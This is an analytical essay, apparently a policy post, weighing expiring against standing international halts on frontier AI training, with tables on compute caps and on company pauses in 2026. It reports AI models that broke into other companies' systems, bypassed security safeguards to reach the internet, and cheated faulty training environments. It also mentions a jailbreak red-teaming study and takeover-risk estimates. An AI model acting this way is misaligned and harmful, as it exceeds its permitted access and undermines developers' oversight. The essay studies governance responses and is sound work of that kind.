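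Finke gives no rule for what happens if the parties agree on neither extension nor termination. The five-year limit suggests that the halt would lapse. But Finke lists termination alongside extension as something the parties may agree to, and they would not need to agree to terminate a treaty that had already ended. A government that wanted to keep the halt could therefore argue that it continues until the parties decide otherwise. The lapse is probably the better reading, since an end date normally takes effect unless somebody changes it. But governments had a similar argument for years over Article X of the Non-Proliferation Treaty, and they would have it again here.

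The number of governments that must agree matters too. Finke assumes that all the parties would have to accept an extension, and suggests as a variation that a chosen group of them could decide. NATO's 32 members and China make 33 governments. If each had a 98 percent chance of accepting the extension, and they decided independently, all 33 would accept it only 51 percent of the time. A government that refused might not even have an AI industry. Finke doesn't say whether the parties could agree to a second extension.

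The plan has a good reason for using a fixed term. Nobody can write accurate conditions for ending a halt today, and five years under a cap would show how the restrictions affect safety research. Finke grades each way of ending a halt on accuracy, how easily governments can verify it, how much control it leaves them, and precedent. A fixed time limit scores high on verification and precedent but low on accuracy, which gets the most weight. Finke uses the fixed term to give the parties time to agree on something better, but if they fail, they are left with the low-scoring rule. One more sentence in the plan could fix this, for example by keeping the cap in place for two years after a deadlock or by naming a fallback rule.

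### Tests for lifting a halt

Some critics see the lack of an agreed way to end a halt as an obstacle to any halt. Finke writes that work on AI agreements has concentrated on the restrictions and paid little attention to ending them. This criticism is only half right about Scher and colleagues, who do name conditions for ending a halt. They want an established consensus that methods for aligning superintelligence, or making it do what people intend, work. They also want strong controls on misuse and on the spread of the technology, and a globally monitored project to develop AI cautiously.

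They are less clear about who would declare these conditions met. Their executive council governs the agreement and can change the compute thresholds, so presumably the United States and China would decide together, each with a reverse veto. Finke adds that if the conditions require a particular country to take part in the global project, that country can keep the halt in force by staying out.

Finke also considers easier tests, but most of them give someone a reason to cheat. For example, a council might relax the cap after a period without serious AI incidents. Anyone who wanted the halt to continue could then cause incidents deliberately. One database lists 370 incidents in 2025 and attributes 211 of them to malicious actors. A period without incidents would also be weak evidence that stronger systems, which nobody had been allowed to build, were safe.

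Another possible test is whether a model resists attempts to make it produce harmful material. Finke describes an experiment by Zou and colleagues, who paid testers to attack a protected model for a total of 3,000 hours. No tester got harmful output on all ten test cases, though many got it on some. The researchers then opened the challenge to the public, and within five days several people had succeeded on all ten. A council that used such a test would have to fix in advance how many people attack the model and for how long, since the same model could pass a small test and fail a larger one.

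The AI Futures Project's risk limit would not need a single decision to lift a halt, because a company could train whenever its estimated risk was low enough. As an example, the project supposes that a race at full speed from AI that automates coding to AI that outperforms top experts at nearly everything would take a year and a half and carry a 75 percent chance of an irreversible AI takeover. Regulation might cut that to about 40 percent while keeping the United States ahead of China. Spreading that risk over three companies gives each a limit of roughly 1 percent a month. By comparison, American aviation rules allow a one-in-a-billion chance of catastrophic failure per flight hour.

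The project admits that the assessors would have to be competent and that companies would press them for low estimates. It also warns that a government could use subjective judgments to punish a company it disliked. A compute limit is cruder but applies equally to everyone.

Finke ends by suggesting that governments could ban AI systems with particular abilities, such as copying themselves without help or carrying out cyberattacks above a certain level. Such a ban might not need a lifting test and could stand forever, because it would target the danger directly instead of using compute as a stand-in. But nobody yet has a way to measure these abilities that a determined developer couldn't fool.

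### The halts of 2026

Governments have not agreed on a halt, but one government and two companies stopped some AI work in 2026. In June the US government suspended Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models by order, then lifted the order. Later that summer the two companies paused some training after their models attacked other organisations' computers.

In July, during an internal test, OpenAI models broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI then stopped reinforcement learning, the training stage in which a model learns by trial and reward, for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) says staff used the time to strengthen the research environments and monitoring. The largest planned run stayed on hold until the company had "more evidence of alignment". Many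 other jobs stayed paused until staff had moved them to more secure systems.

OpenAI also wrote a default into its daily monitoring. If an automated monitor raises its highest alert, staff have 30 minutes to establish that it is a false alarm. If they can't, they are expected to pause the activity. So the activity stops when staff are unsure, as it would under a standing halt. The pause does little harm when it affects only one job and the same people can restart it an hour later.

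In late September OpenAI again paused training of its latest models. Slashdot's *After Dozens of Incidents at OpenAI and Anthropic, OpenAI Pauses Model Training* (2026) quotes an Associated Press report that the decision came hours after the company disclosed a review of several incidents from the summer. Lotz connects the delay to an internal model that had bypassed security safeguards and reached the internet. The two-week pause evidently did not settle whether the safeguards were good enough.

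Anthropic mostly held back individual training environments, the simulated tasks in which a model practises. *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes a freeze on all changes to these environments, which lasted about a month in April, because faulty ones were arriving faster than staff could check them. Staff flagged more than 10 percent of the environments in use and restored each one only after fixing it. After the summer's incidents, the company paused its higher-risk environments for several weeks. Most training had resumed by the end of August, but some environments were to stay paused until someone had reviewed them by hand.

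These are small standing halts, and they seem to have worked fairly well. Each covers one item, a reviewer can check it in days, and a single company makes the decision. But Anthropic found that reviewers had sometimes dismissed a monitor's warning as a false alarm and let a flawed environment stay in training. An AI council would have the same problem on a larger scale if the people judging whether a halt's conditions for lifting had been met wanted the work to restart.

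On 30 November 2026 Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, for its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (Eadicicco, 2026) described a pause in releases, but *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes a paragraph about pretraining.

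Amodei's statements imply two different defaults for January. Anthropic had decided to "require a higher standard of alignment and security" before training the next generation, which puts the burden on those who want to start. But CyberScoop's *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (2026) quotes Amodei as saying that the company could wait longer "if we are not satisfied" by January, which puts the burden on those who want to wait. The ambiguity may do no harm here, because Amodei runs the company and can settle the matter, but it would matter in an agreement between two governments.

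Anthropic has also adopted, as an experiment, a waiting period that ends automatically. After training a model that "advances the frontier", it will wait 14 days before using the model to improve future ones.

| Halt in 2026 | What ends it | Closest to |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's two-week training pause | the company, once it had strengthened its safeguards | unclear |
| OpenAI's largest planned run | more evidence of alignment | standing |
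| OpenAI's unprotected research jobs | a move to more secure systems | standing |
| Anthropic's high-risk environments | manual review or an updated monitor | standing |
| Anthropic's pretraining delay | January, unless the company extends it | expiring |
| Anthropic's waiting period | 14 days | expiring |

The companies set conditions for ending halts on particular things that looked dangerous, and dates for ending general slowdowns. This division is sensible because a reviewer can judge whether an environment rewards cheating, but nobody can tell on a given day whether a whole company has slowed down enough. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) reports that Helen Toner, a former OpenAI board member, argued that pacing should mean "enough time" to meet a reasonable safety standard, not a fixed delay. Axios added that there was no assurance that either company would take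 enough time.

Outsiders also can't tell how much a company gives up by pausing. A commenter on StanislavKrym's post asked whether Anthropic had just finished pretraining some models and would have spent the six weeks on later stages of training anyway. Another replied that an employee would expose such a public deception. In *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks* (Nolan, 2026), former OpenAI employee Steven Adler says the field needs "predictable, verifiable pacing across the frontier, not just ad hoc decisions to slow down".

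Lifland's estimates suggest the effect is small. In the AI Futures Project's model, the six-week pretraining delay puts off dangerous capabilities by a median of only two or three days, though Lifland thinks this is slightly too low. The 14-day wait would delay the full automation of AI research by about two weeks if Anthropic kept it throughout the period of rapid progress. The pretraining delay has less effect because Anthropic's researchers can keep improving their methods during it and will apply the improvements to the delayed model.

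### What builds up under a cap

A cap on training compute has the same gap, which becomes large over several years because developers under the cap can still find better algorithms, collect more data and, unless the treaty forbids it, buy more chips.

Suppose that better algorithms make training three times as efficient every year. After five years, the same compute would do 3^5, or 243, times as much work. Suppose also that the largest run before the halt used 10^26 operations, that the cap is 10^24, and that companies neither gain nor lose chips.

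| Years under the cap | Gain in efficiency | Largest legal run, in operations at today's efficiency | Largest run if the cap ends |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 10^24 | 10^26 |
| 1 | 3 | 3 × 10^24 | 3 × 10^26 |
| 2 | 9 | 9 × 10^24 | 9 × 10^26 |
| 5 | 243 | 2.4 × 10^26 | 2.4 × 10^28 |

After a little over four years, models trained legally under the cap would match the strongest pre-halt models. On the day the cap ended, a company could train a model effectively 243 times larger than the old frontier and 100 times larger than anything it had trained in the previous five years, and nobody would have had a chance to test the models in between. If the company had quadrupled its chips in the meantime, the two figures would be 972 and 400.

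The assumed threefold yearly gain in training efficiency is close to one measurement. In 2024 the research group Epoch AI estimated that the compute needed to reach a given performance in language models had halved about every eight months between 2012 and 2023, a gain of just under threefold a year. Over five years that gives a 181-fold gain, but the estimated halving time ranged from five to 14 months, so the gain could be anything from about 4,100-fold to 20-fold. In September 2026 Epoch AI estimated that the cost of reaching a given benchmark score falls about 13-fold a year. That figure mostly describes the cost of using a model, so it can't simply replace the assumed rate for training.

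A halt would probably slow these gains, because researchers test new algorithms by running experiments and a cap would rule out the largest ones. The research ban in Scher and colleagues' draft would slow them further. If the two together cut the yearly gain from threefold to 1.5-fold, the five-year total would fall from 243-fold to about 8-fold. But a research ban is harder to verify than a limit on data centres, because an idea can exist in somebody's notebook, so Scher and colleagues rely partly on interviews and whistleblowers.

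The AI Futures Project warns that a company under a pause might use its permitted models to generate training data and store it for later. This would look like ordinary use to an inspector who only counts chips. The project suggests that companies agree not to buy AI-generated data from outside or train on their customers' data. Auditors with nearly the same access as employees would check that companies comply.

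The project considers unused chips more dangerous under an international agreement than under a domestic one, because an international agreement can last much longer. If the agreement then dissolved, the idle compute could drive very fast progress. In *AI 2040*, its longer plan, the project therefore proposed an arrangement it calls mutually assured compute destruction.

All this also accumulates under a standing halt, and one lifted after 20 years would release far more than an expiring halt that lapsed after five. The default mainly affects how the release happens. An expiring halt with no fallback rule goes from the full cap to no cap overnight. Members who lift a standing halt can choose how far to raise the cap, and Finke expects a series of gradual increases. With the figures in the table, they could go from 10^24 to 10^26 in four steps of about threefold and study the new models after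 each step.

### Preparing for a lapse

If companies know when a halt will expire, they can prepare for that date. According to figures that Finke cites, the fastest frontier data centre so far took about four months to build, and the fastest planned gigawatt data centre should take 12. A company that thought a renewal would fail could start building a year before the halt expired and begin training on the first day after it. Soviet weapons scientists similarly prepared for weeks before the 1961 tests, while the moratorium still held.

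A company could have reason to prepare for training during a halt even if it thought a lapse was unlikely. If preparing costs $1 billion and being first to train is worth $20 billion, preparing is worthwhile whenever the chance of a lapse is above 5 percent. The true cost may be lower, since a company can use a new data centre to serve customers if the halt continues. Each company would also expect its rivals to prepare, which increases what it would lose by being late.

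Preparing for a halt to lapse may make the lapse more likely. A company that has built a large data centre loses more from each further year of the halt, so it has more reason to lobby against renewal. Governments that see rivals building may conclude that the halt is nearly over and stop defending it.

Finke suggests extending the restrictions to cover preparation, but admits that this would make them harder to enforce. Inspectors can measure a training run, but a data centre looks much the same whether its owner plans to serve customers or train a model. The cap on unmonitored chips in Scher and colleagues' draft would help. Any new cluster of more than 16 chips would be in a facility that inspectors already watched, so they would at least know how much compute was ready for training.

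Companies will also prepare for the end of a standing halt if members expect a lifting vote to pass, or if a government gives notice that it is leaving. But opponents of the halt have to win that vote first, and a company that prepares too early may pay for years of waiting. The 12-month notice in Scher and colleagues' treaty is long enough to build even the gigawatt data centre. Finke deliberately chose a four-month notice, which is only just long enough to build the fastest one so far. Finke pictures a country outside the treaty that has obtained enough chips to match the leading members and is starting to build. Members would need to be able to leave and resume before that country finished.

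### What a standing halt risks

The growth in efficiency that makes a lapse dangerous also makes a long halt harder to police. If efficiency triples every year, a run that needs 10^26 operations today would need about 4 × 10^23 after five years. That is below the threshold for Scher and colleagues' prohibition, though the run would still need approval. After about eight and a half years, it would need fewer than 10^22 operations and no approval. Members could vote to lower the thresholds, but on a council of two, either the United States or China could block the change.

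Secret projects would benefit most from this, since a smaller run needs fewer hidden chips. Scher and colleagues propose to find existing chips through supply records, power consumption, intelligence work and surprise inspections. They think inspectors can verify the limits because frontier training takes thousands of expensive, specialised chips. Verification would become harder if chips spread more widely or other countries learned to make them, and Scher and colleagues warn that delay makes both more likely. The AI Futures Project calls computing power outside an agreement "dark compute" and wants governments to limit it before they negotiate anything.

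Countries outside the halt could also catch up openly. Scher and colleagues estimate that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. If the United States and China paused together but didn't enforce the halt elsewhere, the next country might need a couple of years. The AI Futures Project puts the American lead over China at four to eight months, but thinks China would take about a year to catch up after an American halt because Chinese companies learn so much from American models and algorithms.

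By these estimates, a purely American halt can safely stand for a year at most before its supporters must bring in China or give it up. A halt that includes both countries could stand longer, but it would still have to attract or restrain all other states within a few years. Scher and colleagues expect most states to follow the two leaders, with sanctions for those that refuse. Finke is more cautious and assumes that some capable states will stay out. Finke includes a withdrawal clause mainly for that reason, and would omit it if every capable state joined.

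Engineers might be able to enforce a default through the chips. Finke mentions proposals under which members jointly hold the keys to one another's AI infrastructure, so that any of them could stop everyone's development by withholding its key. A halt enforced this way would continue after a failed vote and be hard to cheat on. It would also give every key holder a reverse veto over everyone's AI, including permitted uses if the system couldn't distinguish them from training. Finke hopes governments build such a system but doesn't assume they will.

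Scher and colleagues concede several other drawbacks. A lasting halt would give up the American lead and might expose secrets to foreign inspectors. It could also create openings for authoritarian control, though they think the present course is riskier. Governments would monitor data centres, interview researchers and restrict what scientists may study, possibly for decades. A standing default makes this intrusion worse, because the monitoring agency also continues unless somebody votes to end it.

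### The dispute over indefinite pauses

Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, calls stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable". He argues that authoritarian states must not build AI first, that its benefits are great, and that companies can build it safely. He adds that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe otherwise.

Scher and colleagues point out that Amodei has also put the chance of a civilisation-scale catastrophe at between 10 and 25 percent, which is at least as high as the 10 percent they consider unacceptable. The two sides therefore disagree less about the danger than about how quickly developers can reduce it. In the first of the two essays, Amodei writes that an extra year or two before models reach critical abilities could greatly reduce the risk if researchers used it well. Lifland thinks making the risk very small will take many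 years, and Scher and colleagues say it could take decades. Finke cites Anthony Aguirre, who argued in 2023 that people should never build some levels of AI.

The choice of default largely follows from these estimates of how long safety research will take. If a year or two is enough, a five-year expiring halt gives the research all the time it needs, and a standing halt mostly adds the risk of staying in place after it is no longer needed. If the work takes 20 years, an expiring halt has to win repeated renewal votes before the research is finished. In Aguirre's view, even a standing halt with a test for lifting it is too weak.

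Nobody can yet show which estimate is right, but the events of 2026 bear on it. Amodei thinks the pause proposed in 2023 made little sense because the models of that time were too weak to teach researchers much. He compares studying them to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. Today's models can deceive, cheat and attack computers, so a halt that left them available for research would be more useful now than in 2023. But the events of 2026 also count against the shorter estimates, because Anthropic's models broke into real systems that summer even though the company had overhauled its training environments in April.

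Lifland answers the objection about China by proposing that the United States pause AI research as soon as possible and then negotiate. The pause would gain time and show China that the United States was serious. If talks failed and the Chinese government seemed determined to race, the United States would resume, as slowly as it could without falling behind. The AI Futures Project argues that an American slowdown would slow China down too, since Chinese companies would have weaker models to learn from and less to steal.

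This pause stands until lifted, and lifting it depends on someone's judgment of Chinese intentions. American companies would have a strong incentive to declare early that the talks had failed, and officials would struggle to prove them wrong. A fixed review, for example after nine months, might make the plan more believable to both sides, because China would know when the Americans were likely to resume.

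There is an argument for Amodei's position when a company acts alone. RogerDearnaley, a commenter on StanislavKrym's post, gave the example of supposing that things go well 80 percent of the time if Anthropic builds advanced AI quickly and 60 percent of the time if another company does. Stopping alone would then make a good outcome less likely, although a 20 percent chance of disaster is still terrible. The argument depends on the company being right that it is the safer builder, which its rivals presumably believe about themselves. It is also not an argument against a halt that binds all of them.

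Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, objects that Amodei gives no argument for his claim that the right choices can make the risks very small. Mowshowitz thinks careful operations solve most problems with today's systems, but that even the best current practice is "woefully inadequate" for superintelligence. Amodei also admits that being first speeds up everyone else.

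The dispute is partly about the burden of proof. Under Amodei's rule, development continues until the company becomes convinced that it can't be safe. The October 2025 statement would halt development until scientists are convinced that it can be. If the evidence persuades nobody, Anthropic keeps training models under the first rule, while everybody waits under the second. As long as the evidence is this weak, whoever chooses the default largely decides whether development continues.

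Critics of indefinite pauses have a stronger case on political feasibility. Scher and colleagues concede that the political will for their treaty does not exist, and propose reaching it in stages. Finke reports that at the World Economic Forum in January 2026, the heads of Anthropic and Google DeepMind both said they would prefer a slower pace of AI development but doubted that an international agreement was feasible. Getting governments to sign in the next few years may require offering them a date on which they can leave.
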